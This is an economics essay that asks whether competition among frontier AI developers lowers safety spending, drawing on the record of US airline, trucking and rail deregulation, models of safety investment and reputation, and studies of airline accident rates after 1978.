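# Does competition among AI developers raise or erode safety investment? The evidence from transport deregulation

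## The question and the argument behind it

Economic deregulation removes government control over the prices firms charge, the routes they serve and the entry of new firms into their market. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978 and its trucking firms and railways in 1980, but it kept safety regulation, the rules and inspections that set minimum standards for equipment, staff and procedures. Moses and Savage (1988), in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, recall opponents' warning to Congress that airlines competing on price would skimp on maintenance, crew training and new aircraft, making flying more dangerous. Opponents of trucking deregulation gave a similar warning about road safety. Economists have since tested both warnings against accident and maintenance records.

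Many people now argue, similarly, that competition among frontier AI developers will reduce their spending on safety. These developers are the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Transport offers a test of the general idea because Congress changed the economic rules at known dates and left the safety rules in place. Airlines are the best documented case. Borenstein and Rose (2013), in *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?*, point out that the US government has published detailed figures on individual carriers since the regulated era, and that few other countries have comparable data.

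### What the regulators controlled

Congress brought airline fares and routes under federal control in 1938, and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) regulated them for four decades. Airlines needed the Board's approval for their routes and fares. Continental Airlines spent eight years seeking the right to fly between Denver and San Diego and finally sued the Board, according to Navasarkian (2022), *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector and the 1978 Airline Deregulation*. According to Borenstein and Rose, the CAB admitted no new national airline after 1938, and mergers had reduced the original sixteen to eleven by the late 1970s. In 1958, 23 of the hundred largest city-pair markets were effectively monopolies and another 57 were effectively duopolies. The Board generally approved industry-wide fare increases and rejected discounts, arguing that discounts hurt competitors or discriminated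 between passengers.

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had similar powers over freight on land. Congress created it in 1887 to oversee the railways and added trucking in 1935. According to the economist Thomas Gale Moore, writing for the online library Econlib, the ICC would refuse a new trucking firm if an existing one merely said that it wanted the traffic. Firms had to file their rates thirty days in advance, and rivals could protest against them. From 1948, an exemption from antitrust law also let truckers fix rates jointly. Route rules could force long detours. A firm that had bought the rights from Cleveland to Buffalo and from Buffalo to Pittsburgh had to haul freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, although the direct road was much shorter.

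### What the three Acts removed

The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* removed the CAB's powers in stages. Airlines could immediately set fares up to 50% below a standard industry level, and the Board could reject those fares as too low only if it judged them predatory. The Board's main powers over routes lapsed at the end of 1981, and its powers over domestic fares lapsed on 1 January 1983. The Board itself closed two years later.

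Congress had heard the safety argument and addressed it in the law. It declared that deregulation should bring "no diminution of the high standard of safety" and ordered the Secretary of Transportation to report every January on whether safety had declined, with data on accidents, rule violations and the number of inspectors needed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to certify pilots, set safety rules and run air traffic control. But Moses and Savage report that the FAA had many more airlines to watch after 1978 and, until the mid-1980s, fewer resources for inspecting them. In 1981 the government also dismissed most of its air traffic controllers for striking illegally. Either change could have affected accidents, so each is a possible confounder, meaning another change from the same period that could account for the result.

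The *Motor Carrier Act of 1980* reversed the entry test for trucking. An applicant now had to show that it was fit, willing and able to provide a service that met some public demand. Objectors had to prove that the service would harm the public, and an existing carrier's loss of business was no longer enough. The ICC could not block a rate as too high or too low if it changed by no more than 10 percent in a year, and the ICC could widen that band. The Act ended the detours through cities like Buffalo and, from 1984, stopped groups of truckers from voting on the rates a single carrier charged over its own lines. As a safeguard, it also required interstate carriers to show that they could pay at least $750,000 in damages, by insurance or other means, and $5 million if they carried cargoes such as bulk explosives or poison gas.

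In the *Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, Congress found that railways had the lowest earnings of any form of transport and would be $16 billion to $20 billion short of the capital they needed by 1985. The Act let a railway set any rate above a reasonable minimum, unless the ICC found that it dominated the market for that traffic. Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Staggers Act of 1980* lists other freedoms, including private contracts with shippers and the right to abandon a line within 75 days if nobody protested. Congress stated that it would promote a "safe and efficient" railway system by letting railways earn adequate revenues. It expected deregulation to raise railway earnings but to lower prices in the air and on the road. If tight margins endanger safety, railway deregulation should have improved it.

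### Four things called competition

People who argue about competition and safety often mean different kinds of competition. The most familiar kind is price competition. A firm that has to match a rival's lower fare collects less from each passenger, and unless its costs also fall, it has less to spend on everything, including safety.

Free entry brings in firms with no track record. Critics of deregulation expected new entrants, firms that began service after the market opened, to have inexperienced managers, cheaper staff and older equipment. Entry also changes how established firms behave, because a high price on any route now attracts a competitor.

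Under regulation, airlines could not undercut each other's fares, so they competed on quality, with more frequent flights, better meals and newer aircraft. The CAB encouraged the use of newer aircraft by refusing to let airlines with older, slower planes charge less. By the early 1970s, flights were so frequent that the average plane flew less than half full. The economist Alfred Kahn, who later chaired the CAB, wrote in 1971 that where regulation holds prices up, competition "will tend to raise cost to the level of price". Borenstein and Rose note that high fares therefore did not give airlines unusually high profits, whereas regulated trucking firms did earn them. Airlines were thus already competing hard before deregulation in 1978 shifted competition from quality to price. Some of what they had competed on, such as newer aircraft, had safety value as a by-product.

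A race is a rivalry in which being first brings a large advantage, so a competitor that spends time on safety may lose that advantage. Airlines faced little of this kind of rivalry after deregulation. An airline that opened a route a month early gained a month of ticket sales, and a rival could then start flying the same route. If the first company to build a much more capable AI model gains a lasting lead, a company that spends an extra month on testing risks losing far more than a month's revenue. It might cut its testing short even if it had plenty of money, and the pressure to do so would not show up in data on prices or profit margins.

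### Safety investment and safety outcomes

Safety investment is the money, staff, time or computing power that a firm gives up to lower the chance or the harm of accidents. At an airline, it consists mainly of maintaining aircraft, hiring and training good crews, and replacing old aircraft with newer, safer ones. It also includes time, because an airline loses revenue when it grounds a plane with a faulty instrument or lets a tired crew rest. Critics of deregulation alleged that airlines were pressing pilots to fly anyway.

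An AI developer's safety investment consists mainly of safety research, testing before release, monitoring models in use, security against theft and intrusion, and holding back finished models until the company has dealt with known dangers. Safety work uses computing power, an expense with no close parallel at an airline. A chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next model or serve a paying customer at the same time.

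Transport researchers measure safety outcomes by counting accidents, deaths or incidents. They usually divide the count by exposure, the amount of activity that could have led to an accident, such as departures or miles. The number of people boarding US flights rose by 52 percent between 1977 and 1986, so the number of crashes alone would have been a poor guide to each passenger's risk. For AI, it is less obvious what to count as an accident or what to divide by.

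Safety investment and safety outcomes do not always move together. Aircraft and air traffic control had been improving for forty years, and Moses and Savage credit those improvements, rather than deregulation, with most of the fall in airline accidents after 1978. An airline could have cut its maintenance during those years and still seen its accident rate fall, only more slowly. The accident record should therefore be compared with what would have happened without deregulation, which nobody can observe directly. Spending can also fall without harm if it was buying little safety.

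Cuts in safety spending may also take time to cause more accidents. John Nance argued in *Blind Trust*, a book on airline safety, that airlines had long done more than the FAA required and had built up a safety buffer. This buffer, which comes from past investment in training, equipment and maintenance, keeps accidents low for a while after a firm cuts its spending. On this view, the good record of the early 1980s proved little, since airlines might still have been drawing on the buffer. Moses and Savage thought in 1988 that the data could neither confirm nor refute the idea. But it predicts a later rise in accidents, so the decades since then are a better test than the first few years after deregulation.

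### The argument in five premises

The case against competition among AI developers can be set out as a chain:

1. Competition lowers firms' margins or raises the cost of delay.
2. Firms under that pressure cut safety investment.
3. The cuts cause more accidents than there would otherwise have been.
4. Customers, courts and regulators do not stop the cuts.
5. AI developers are in the same position.

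Fares, profits, and the entry and failure of firms are evidence of whether competition created pressure (premise 1). Maintenance spending, aircraft age and truck condition show whether firms responded by cutting safety investment (premise 2). To find out whether such cuts cause accidents (premise 3), researchers have compared accident rates before and after deregulation, between profitable and struggling firms, and between new entrants and established ones.

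The fourth premise matters because a firm that saves on safety may lose money later if passengers avoid it after a crash, victims sue or inspectors impose fines. Evidence on bookings and share prices after crashes, on insurance and on FAA enforcement shows how strong these checks are. They are weaker because passengers cannot see how well an airline maintains its engines, and a new airline has no record to judge by.

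National accident figures test the first four premises together. If accidents did not rise above what they would have been without deregulation, at least one premise is false, but the total is not enough to identify which. The implications for AI depend on which one it is. If airlines wanted to cut corners and FAA inspectors prevented it, the finding would give little reassurance about an industry with weaker inspection. If airlines never wanted to cut corners, because a crash would lose them so much business, the lesson would depend on whether an AI developer loses as much from an accident.

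Transport records cannot establish that AI developers are in the same position (premise 5). Establishing that requires comparing the two industries and looking at evidence from fields where firms or people do race to be first, such as the design of new aircraft and scientific discovery.

### How real the pressure was

Airline fares fell in real terms after 1977. Moses and Savage report that the average revenue from carrying one passenger one mile rose from 8.3 to 10.8 cents between 1977 and 1986, but fell 23 percent after adjusting for inflation. Part of the fall came from cheaper fuel.

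Deregulation's contribution is harder to determine. Moses and Savage state that real fares had risen by 17.7 percent in the nine years before the reforms, but Borenstein and Rose found that real fares per mile fell by 2.1 percent a year from 1968 to 1978 and by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after. Borenstein and Rose's figures, which come from a series that runs to 2011, are probably the safer guide. If they are right, the fall after 1978 merely continued an earlier trend.

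Borenstein and Rose therefore compared actual fares with an estimate of what regulated fares would have been. They used a formula the CAB devised in the 1970s, which the Department of Transportation still updates. It set fares by distance, based on industry costs, a 12 percent return and the assumption that 55 percent of seats would be full. Actual fares in 2011 were 26 percent below the formula, but planes that year flew 83 percent full. If four-fifths of the cost of a flight is the same regardless of how many people are on board, then carrying 1.51 times as many passengers (83 divided by 55) lowers the cost per passenger to 0.2 + 0.8/1.51, or about 73 percent of the formula's figure. That 27 percent reduction is enough to account for the whole gap. The correction may go too far, since airlines filled their planes partly by competing on price.

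Fares are only indirect evidence for the safety argument, because margins don't shrink when fares fall no faster than costs. Airline turnover is stronger evidence. Forty-seven new airlines had joined the industry by 1984. Between 1984 and 1987, forty-eight carriers left through merger or collapse, and of the airlines that had begun interstate service by 1984, only seven were still flying in 1990. Established airlines suffered too. Five of the six largest in 2011 had been through bankruptcy at least once. Some airlines had also lost money under the CAB, but few had faced rivals that could enter at will.

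The evidence of pressure is more direct in trucking. Moses and Savage count about 19,000 additional firms in the years after the 1980 Act, and by 1990 there were over 40,000 licensed carriers, well over double the 1980 figure, according to Econlib. Operating licences also lost nearly all their value once anyone fit to operate could get one. In the 1970s truckers had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for the right to carry certain goods on certain routes, which in effect bought them protection from competitors.

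Profits shrank as well. The industry measures profitability by the operating ratio, a firm's expenses as a percentage of its revenue. The average ratio for the twenty largest trucking firms rose from 94.0 in 1980 to 96.4 in 1985. Their operating margin, the share of revenue left as profit before interest and tax, fell by two-fifths, from 6.0 to 3.6 percent. Moses and Savage reason that lower revenue must have caused the drop, since fuel prices fell over the period and firms kept labour costs in check.

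The weak economy of the early 1980s, rather than deregulation, may explain some of the industry's troubles. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, blamed the economy and not the reform for unemployment in trucking, though it also found that the Act had increased competition and the number of firms. The slump could have hurt profits too, but it does not explain why large firms lost so much full-truckload freight to small firms with lower rates. The operating ratios exclude those small firms, which worked in the part of the business where Moses and Savage thought competition had increased most.

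## How competition can push safety spending up or down

A firm spends on safety to avoid losses, and competition changes how much it stands to lose. Lower profit margins therefore do not necessarily make a firm spend less on safety. Whether firms under pressure cut safety investment (premise 2) depends on conditions that differ between industries, and even between firms in the same industry.

### A simple model of the choice

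The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a firm chooses an amount s to spend on safety each year. An accident happens with probability p(s), which falls as spending rises. If there is an accident, the firm pays damages L and loses future profit V because some customers leave. The firm chooses s to minimise its expected total cost:

s + p(s)(L + V)

Suppose also that each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before, so that p(s) = p₀·exp(−ks). Here p₀ is the probability of an accident if the firm spends nothing, and k measures how quickly spending reduces it. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected losses by exactly one dollar. That happens when k·p₀·exp(−ks)·(L + V) = 1, which gives

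s* = (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·(L + V))

Let p₀ be 0.10, k be 0.5 per $1 million and L be $20 million. The firm's best choice then depends on V:

| Future profit at stake (V) | Total at stake (L + V) | Safety spending (s*) | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $40 million | $1.4 million | 5% |
| $80 million | $100 million | $3.2 million | 2% |
| $180 million | $200 million | $4.6 million | 1% |

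Doubling the total at stake halves the chance of an accident and adds $1.4 million to safety spending. If the total is $20 million or less, the firm spends nothing. With these numbers, it would spend nothing if it faced only damages, so all its safety spending depends on the profit it fears losing.

That profit is roughly the margin on each customer multiplied by the number of customers an accident would drive away. Competition lowers the margin but makes it easier for customers to leave. Suppose an airline earns $40 on each journey and would lose 2 million journeys after a crash, so that V is $80 million. If competition cuts the margin to $10 and passengers are no more likely to leave, V falls to $20 million and safety spending drops by more than half. If the margin falls only to $30, but new rivals on every route increase the loss after a crash to 6 million journeys, V rises to $180 million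 and spending goes up.

Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* uses a similar model of an airline's costs. For each flight, the airline pays e(S) for prevention and bears an expected crash cost of (1 − S)D, where S is the probability of avoiding a crash and D is the cost of a crash, including the damaged aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost future revenue. Savage points out that no rational airline would offer less safety than the level that minimises this total, because below that level extra safety would cut its costs and attract passengers. It might offer more if passengers would pay for it. The illustration above leaves out that reward. It also leaves out what a firm loses through delay, which matters in models where firms race.

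### More rivals and closer rivals

In the standard economic model of product liability, competition has no effect on safety (Daughety and Reinganum 2016, *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*). Making each unit safer raises its production cost but lowers the expected harm it causes. A monopolist and a competitive firm both choose the level of safety at which the sum of these two costs is lowest. The liability rule doesn't change this choice, provided customers know how safe the product is. A firm that must compensate victims bears the harm directly, while a firm that need not do so gets a lower price, because customers deduct the expected harm from what they are willing to pay. If customers don't know how safe the product is, a firm that owes no compensation will spend nothing on safety.

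The result also changes when a firm has to invest in safety before it sells anything, as a carmaker does when it develops an airbag. Suppose a safety system costs $10 million and saves $2 per passenger in expected accident costs. A monopoly airline with 8 million passengers would save $16 million and buy it. If four airlines share 10 million passengers equally, each would carry 2.5 million and save only $5 million, so none would buy it. In Daughety and Reinganum's own model, adding firms lowers each firm's safety investment because each firm sells less.

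As firms' products become more alike, investment in safety first falls and then rises. It falls because customers will pay less for any one product, so each firm sells less and invests less in safety. Once the products are close substitutes, a safer product takes many sales from rivals, so firms invest more to win those sales. They may invest more than is best for society, since one firm's gain is partly another's loss. But this incentive depends on others being able to see the investment. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Baumann and Friehe in which neither customers nor rivals can see it, so the incentive disappears and firms invest too little.

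*Competition, product safety, and product liability* (Chen and Hua 2015) reaches a different result for firms that depend on their reputations. In the model, closer substitutes lower the price and therefore the gain from keeping a good reputation. Additional rivals also reduce that gain, but they reduce the money a firm could save by skimping on safety too. After 1978, airlines could enter each other's routes, so they faced both more rivals and closer ones. These models therefore do not give a single prediction for airlines. The effect also depends on the type of spending. Routine maintenance rises with the number of flights, roughly as in the standard model, whereas a training centre is closer to an up-front investment.

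### When a reputation is worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep a promise of high quality that no court could enforce. They assumed that customers discover the quality only after buying, but that everyone then hears about a firm that cheated and stops buying its high-quality product. Even then, the firm keeps its promise only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the firm has no such profits to lose, so it always cheats. Customers who understand this will pay only for the minimum quality.

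Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how high the price must be:

p(q) = c(q) + r(c(q) − c(q₀))

Here c(q) is the cost of the promised quality, c(q₀) is the cost of the lowest quality the firm can get away with, and r is the interest rate over one production period. Suppose a safe flight costs $100 per passenger, a flight that barely meets the legal minimum costs $90, and r is 5 percent. The airline then needs a premium of 50 cents if passengers learn the true quality after one period. Shapiro notes that customers may find safety features hard to judge even after purchase. If passengers have only a one-in-ten chance of learning the true quality each period, the required premium rises to $5, and the airline would lose its reason to stay safe if competition eliminated that premium.

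A minimum standard reduces the premium a firm needs to stay honest because it limits how much the firm can save by cheating. If inspectors enforced a standard that raised the minimum cost per passenger from $90 to $95, the airline would need a premium of $2.50 rather than $5. Congress kept the safety rules in 1978, which made honest behaviour less dependent on high fares, at least to the extent that the FAA enforced the rules.

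The premium can survive free entry. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers know what high quality costs and distrust anyone who offers it too cheaply, so rivals cannot gain by undercutting. Instead, they compete away the profits by spending on advertising, expensive signs and other assets that would lose their value if customers left. These assets work like a deposit that a firm forfeits if it cheats on quality. Air passengers cannot easily judge safety by price, because a low fare may mean that the airline has cut maintenance or that it has filled more of its seats.

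A firm's prospects matter too. Klein and Leffler found that a firm that expects demand to grow needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to lose. If everyone knows when a firm will stop trading, no premium is large enough. The firm will cheat in its last period, so customers will pay only for minimum quality then. That leaves it nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. This doesn't happen if the closing date is uncertain, but a firm that will probably close soon still has less reason to protect its reputation.

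### Firms close to failure

Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage their company does. In the illustration, a firm with $20 million of future profit at stake spends $1.4 million on safety if it expects to pay the full $20 million in damages. If it can pay only $5 million, its total at stake falls from $40 million to $25 million, so it spends about $450,000 on safety and its chance of an accident rises from 5 to 8 percent.

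*The Effects of Imminent Bankruptcy on Stockholder Risk Preferences and Behavior* (Golbe, 1981) argues that when a firm takes more risk without changing its average return, its shareholders keep the larger gains while creditors bear part of the larger losses. Even shareholders who dislike risk in their own finances may therefore want the firm to take more. An airline in trouble, for example, might defer maintenance and hope to avoid an accident until business improves.

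But even a failing airline has reasons to avoid a crash. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, noted that if bankruptcy is costly, firms will avoid risks that could bankrupt them. She added that struggling airlines tended to leave the industry by merging with another carrier rather than selling off their assets. A crash would damage the airline's reputation and lower the price a buyer would pay. Rose concluded that only evidence could settle the question, and tested whether less profitable airlines had more accidents.

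Creditors also have a reason to stop a distressed firm from gambling with their money. Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2012), in *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?*, measured firms' actual distress by the years left before they went bankrupt, and compared it with how distressed they looked on a standard accounting score. Only firms that concealed their distress moved into riskier assets. The study was about investment in general, and a bank may find it harder to notice a skipped inspection than the purchase of a risky business. Still, it suggests that the danger is greatest at firms whose troubles are not yet visible.

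A shortage of cash can have the same effect on a firm that has good reason to be careful. Suppose the firm with $80 million of future profit at stake wants to spend $3.2 million on safety but has only $1 million available. Its chance of an accident is then about 6 percent instead of 2. Another $2.2 million would reduce its expected losses by about $4.1 million, so a well-informed lender should be willing to lend it. But a lender may doubt that the firm would spend the money on safety, or may want its earlier loans repaid.

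Bulow and Shoven (1978), in *Forced Bankruptcy*, modelled the conflicts between shareholders, bondholders and banks over whether to keep a firm going. They found that a firm's survival depends partly on how easily it can sell its assets and when its debts fall due. Two airlines with equal losses could therefore face very different pressure to save money immediately. A loan would help a careful airline that is short of cash, but an airline that expects to escape paying damages might spend the loan on something other than safety. In that case, compulsory insurance, such as Congress required of truckers in 1980, would at least make money available for victims.

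### Why airlines rarely advertise their safety

If passengers could compare airlines' safety, competition might encourage some airlines to offer more of it. Savage shows that, in principle, two airlines on the same route should choose very different levels of safety. One would charge more and attract cautious passengers, while the other would sell cheaper tickets to people less worried about crashing. Both would earn more than if they offered identical safety and competed only on price. The cheaper airline can survive only if the most cautious passengers value safety roughly twice as much as the least cautious.

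Airlines seldom mention rivals' safety records in their advertising, and similar airlines in the same region usually have records that statisticians cannot tell apart. Savage attributes this mainly to poor information. Crashes are so rare that passengers can learn little about an airline from a few years without one, and when one happens, they often cannot tell whether the airline was careless or unlucky. Better indicators, such as how many engines pilots shut down in flight, are hard to obtain and interpret. An airline that paid for extra safety would struggle to convince passengers that it had done so, and could not charge them for it.

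Advertising would not easily solve the problem. People in the industry consider it unseemly for an airline to advertise that it crashes less often than its rivals, and the reminder that planes crash might put passengers off flying. Airlines instead hint at safety, for example by praising their mechanics' experience. Passengers may also ignore a small difference in risk because they assume a crash will not happen to them, yet still notice the safer airline's higher fare. An airline can stand out more easily with its timetable or frequent-flyer scheme.

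The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how hidden quality can ruin a market. If customers cannot tell good products from bad, they will not pay extra for good ones, and every firm cuts quality to the minimum. Savage thinks airlines have avoided this outcome, given how safe flying is. His explanation is that passengers can recognise and avoid a notoriously bad airline, even though they cannot rank the others. He admits that nobody has worked out how an airline becomes notorious or how many crashes it takes. The explanation is therefore plausible but largely untested. The ordinary loss of bookings after a crash also seems to be small and temporary.

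In this situation, an airline gains little by being safer than average but can gain by secretly being less safe. It saves on maintenance immediately, still charges the normal fare, and may fly for years before its accident rate visibly rises. Savage distinguishes this deliberate cheating from cuts by managers who do not understand the danger. In John Nance's account of the industry after 1978, some airline executives could not refuse demands for savings because they could not show how much risk each cut would add. The model at the start of this section assumes that the firm knows how spending affects the chance of an accident. Real airlines know this only roughly, so competition could make them less safe even when recklessness would be unprofitable.

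Some intercontinental routes are exceptions, because passengers can choose between airlines from countries with very different safety records. Savage cites figures for 2000 to 2007 from the statistician Arnold Barnett, who put the risk of death per flight at about 1 in 14 million on airlines from rich countries and about 1 in 800,000 on those from the least safe group of developing countries. Savage believes safety must influence competition on these routes, though he knew of no study measuring whether the riskier airlines had to charge less.

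### Harm to outsiders

People on the ground who are harmed by a plane crash are usually not the airline's customers, so they cannot respond by switching to a competitor. They can influence the airline's safety spending only through the law, and only to the extent that the airline has to pay for the harm. In the illustration, an airline with $80 million of future profit at stake spends $3.2 million on safety if it never has to pay for the $100 million of damage a crash would do on the ground. If it had to pay for that damage, it would spend $4.6 million. Competition does not cause this shortfall, which would remain even if customers could switch airlines more easily.

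Liability insurance could make airlines pay for such risks in advance, but economists disagreed about how well it worked. Rose argued that insurers have a strong incentive to monitor airlines and charge careless ones more. Moses and Savage (1990) argued in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that premiums usually reflect the whole industry's record rather than each carrier's. If they are right, an airline that cuts corners passes part of the cost to its competitors, and safety depends more on government inspection.

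Airline crews have a more direct interest in safety, since they fly far more often than passengers. Rose expected them to resist safety cuts or demand higher pay for the added risk. But she noted that crews who earn much more than they could elsewhere may accept the risk to keep their jobs.

### Rivalry when prices are fixed

Under the CAB's fixed fares, competition could raise spending on safety measures that passengers noticed. When the fare exceeded the cost of carrying one more passenger, an airline that attracted that passenger through better service kept the difference. Once airlines could cut fares, they had a cheaper way to attract passengers, and each additional passenger brought in less profit.

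Savage describes this earlier period with a model in which two airlines charging the same fare both move towards the middle of passengers' tastes and end up equally safe. This fits poorly with his assumption that every passenger prefers more safety. At equal fares, they would all choose the safer airline, so competition should push safety up until any further improvement would cost as much as the profit from the extra passengers it attracted, as Kahn's argument implies.

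If regulation led airlines to spend too much on safety, some reduction after 1978 might have been worthwhile even if it caused more accidents. Moses and Savage made this argument for travellers who would accept a slightly higher risk in return for a much lower fare, and acknowledged that others would be worse off. But fixed fares rewarded only the safety that passengers could see. Passengers could notice a new aircraft much more easily than a well-maintained engine, so deregulation should have weakened the incentive to buy new aircraft more than the incentive to maintain them.

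## Airline accident rates before and after 1978

US airlines had far fewer accidents per flight in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before. Accident rates had been falling since the 1950s, so researchers have compared the rates after 1978 with the earlier trend. Most found that it continued. The main exception is a comparison running to 1996, in which accidents per flight stopped falling soon after deregulation.

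In official US statistics, an accident is an event on a flight in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Rose noted in 1987 that at most about one accident in five was fatal. Researchers usually divide accidents by departures rather than miles, because the beginning and end of a flight are the most dangerous parts. Takeoff and landing take up 2 percent of flight time but account for 58 percent of accidents, while cruising takes up 57 percent of the time and accounts for 6 percent (Oster 2012).

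### Tests that found no break in the trend

Rose assumed that accident rates fell by a constant percentage each year and allowed for a jump at deregulation:

ln(accident rate) = B₀ + B₁·TIME + B₂·DEREG

TIME counts the years, and DEREG is 1 from 1978 on and 0 before. B₂ would be positive if accidents had risen above the trend after deregulation. Using data for 1955 to 1986, Rose found that accidents per departure fell by 6.4 percent a year and that B₂ was slightly negative. The total number of accidents was about 30 percent below its trend. Only the 30 percent result was statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute easily to chance.

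Rose also fitted the trend to the years 1955 to 1977 alone and extended it to 1985. Actual accident rates tended to be slightly below this projection. She preferred to count accidents rather than deaths because twenty accidents that kill 200 people in total suggest a less safe system than one crash that kills 200.

Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, extended the data to 1990. She tested for a sudden jump and for a gradual change in the years since deregulation, and found neither. Total accidents per million departures were 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Passengers were changing planes more often by then, so each trip involved more takeoffs, but adjusting for this only reduced the fall to 52 percent.

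The old trend alone would have produced most of the 54 percent drop, because a rate that falls by 6.4 percent a year halves in about eleven years. Rose also noticed that accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend. She could not tell whether this was chance or a real increase in risk, and she doubted that an effect appearing ten years late should be blamed on deregulation.

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1990) similarly tested whether the trend in passenger deaths per mile travelled changed after 1978, and found that it did not. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, repeated their test and Rose's with data up to 1996 and reached the same conclusion.

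In *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, McKenzie and Shughart found no significant effect of deregulation on the number of deaths on scheduled domestic flights from 1972 to 1986, though they had expected to find that it made flying more dangerous. They controlled for the numbers of air traffic controllers and safety inspectors, the miles passengers flew, and the general downward trend in deaths. They also estimated that deregulation increased flying by an average of 11.4 percent, so they inferred that it had probably lowered the death rate slightly.

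That inference is weak because failing to detect an effect does not show that there was none. The data were fifteen yearly death totals, which ranged from 460 in 1974 to 7 in 1986. With so few observations and so much variation, the analysis could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

Researchers who measured safety without accident counts also found no harm from deregulation. According to Moses and Savage, Kip Viscusi studied injuries among airline workers, and Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston studied the insurance premiums airlines paid.

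### The levelling-off after 1980

Savage also fitted a trend to the years 1960 to 1978 and extended it to 1996. Passenger deaths per mile followed the extended line until the mid-1990s, when five crashes in three years killed everyone or almost everyone on board. Accidents per departure stopped falling around 1980 and ended well above the line.

Savage's figures for the average yearly change in each decade show how much depends on the measure:

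| Decade | Accidents per departure | Fatal accidents per departure | Passenger deaths per passenger mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | −0.4% | −2.2% | −3.7% |
| 1960s | −5.6% | −3.9% | −14.1% |
| 1970s | −8.2% | −7.9% | −7.4% |
| 1980s | −2.1% | +0.6% | −16.4% |
| 1990s | +0.8% | −13.4% | +32.8% |

The five crashes distort the last two figures for deaths per mile. Over the 1980s and 1990s together, deaths per mile fell by 4.3 percent a year.

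A rough calculation shows how much the levelling-off could matter. Suppose airlines had 3 accidents per million departures in 1980, and the rate had kept falling by 7 percent a year, about the average pace of the 1960s and 1970s. By 1996 it would have been a little over 0.9. With 8 million departures a year, that means about 8 accidents instead of the 24 expected at the 1980 rate. Most of the additional 16 would not have been fatal, but if deregulation caused even a quarter of them, the optimistic studies missed something important.

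### How the choice of years and measure decides the answer

Rose's trend starts in 1955, when accidents per departure were hardly falling. Savage's starts in 1960 and covers only the two decades of fastest improvement, so his line is steeper. Small differences in steepness compound over time. After 18 years, a rate falling by 5 percent a year is at 40 percent of its starting level, while one falling by 7 percent a year is at 27 percent. Rose's data also ended in 1990, before accident rates had moved far from the trend line.

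Savage obtained two different answers from much the same data. He repeated the earlier regressions to test whether the change after 1978 was large compared with the usual scatter from year to year, using a trend that partly reflected the slow progress of the 1950s. He also extended the 1960–78 line on a graph, taking its slope as given, and compared the later points with it. The graph clearly shows that progress slowed, but not how confident anyone could have been in 1978 that accident rates would keep falling so fast.

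Journey length accounts for part of the difference between the two measures. The average trip grew from 825 to 990 miles after 1978. Because most of the risk comes from takeoff and landing, making a trip 20 percent longer adds little danger but lowers deaths per mile by about 17 percent. Savage found that deaths per mile in the mid-1990s were half the 1980 level. Correcting for longer trips leaves a fall of about 40 percent, so passengers were still safer. Crashes had also become easier to survive. The average accident killed 80 percent of the passengers on board in the 1950s and less than 40 percent by the 1990s.

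Accidents per departure have the opposite weakness, because they include many events that are nothing like a crash. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, found that a surprisingly common cause of serious injury was turbulence throwing passengers who had ignored the seatbelt sign. If such injuries make up a growing share of accidents, the accident rate can stay level while crashes become rarer.

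Oster and Zorn's results depended on the measure. For the large, long-established airlines, passenger deaths per million boardings were almost unchanged, at 0.36 in 1970–78 and 0.38 in 1979–85. Over the same periods, fatal accidents per million departures fell from 0.38 to 0.22, and accidents with serious injuries fell by nearly two-thirds, from 2.42 to 0.86.

A 1993 doctoral thesis counted only accidents and incidents with causes that airlines could control, and found that deregulation had made these more frequent. The effect was statistically significant but small, and the author did not think it justified a return to regulation. This measure tests the claim that airlines cut corners more directly, since it leaves out bad weather and other people's mistakes. But it relies on a researcher's judgement of what caused each event, and airlines report minor incidents themselves, so the figures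 may reflect changes in reporting. Oster and Zorn also sorted accidents by cause, and found that those within airlines' control had become rarer. The thesis is a reason to examine airlines' behaviour directly, but it does not outweigh the other studies.

### What else changed after 1978

According to Rose, the technology behind the long fall in accidents included jet aircraft, radar, automatic pilots, electronic landing aids, ground-proximity warnings and better flight simulators. Extending the trend beyond 1978 assumes that such improvements would have continued at the same pace, but Savage argues that they did not. In 1996, Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the backbone of the domestic fleet, and air traffic control used much the same technology as in 1980. On this view, accidents levelled off because the industry had already gained most of the safety benefit of jets.

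Critics could reply that deregulation held technology back by removing the high fares that had paid for new aircraft. Savage considers this speculative. He argues that the older jets were very good designs, that falling fuel prices reduced the benefit of replacing them, and that the FAA would probably have struggled to modernise air traffic control under any economic rules. His argument is stronger for air traffic control than for aircraft, because the CAB's fixed fares did encourage airlines to buy newer planes. But specialists in the 1990s disagreed about whether the latest jets were safer than the ones they replaced, so keeping older planes may have done little harm.

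The controllers' strike of 1981 is a different kind of confounder, because it should have made flying more dangerous. According to McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, the government fired nearly 10,000 controllers, and there were still fewer in 1987 than before the strike. If the shortage had any effect on the accident rate, it made deregulation look worse than it was. McKenzie adds that the strike could well have happened without deregulation. Rose reports from Oster and Zorn's later work that accidents caused by controllers' errors fell at least as fast as accidents in general.

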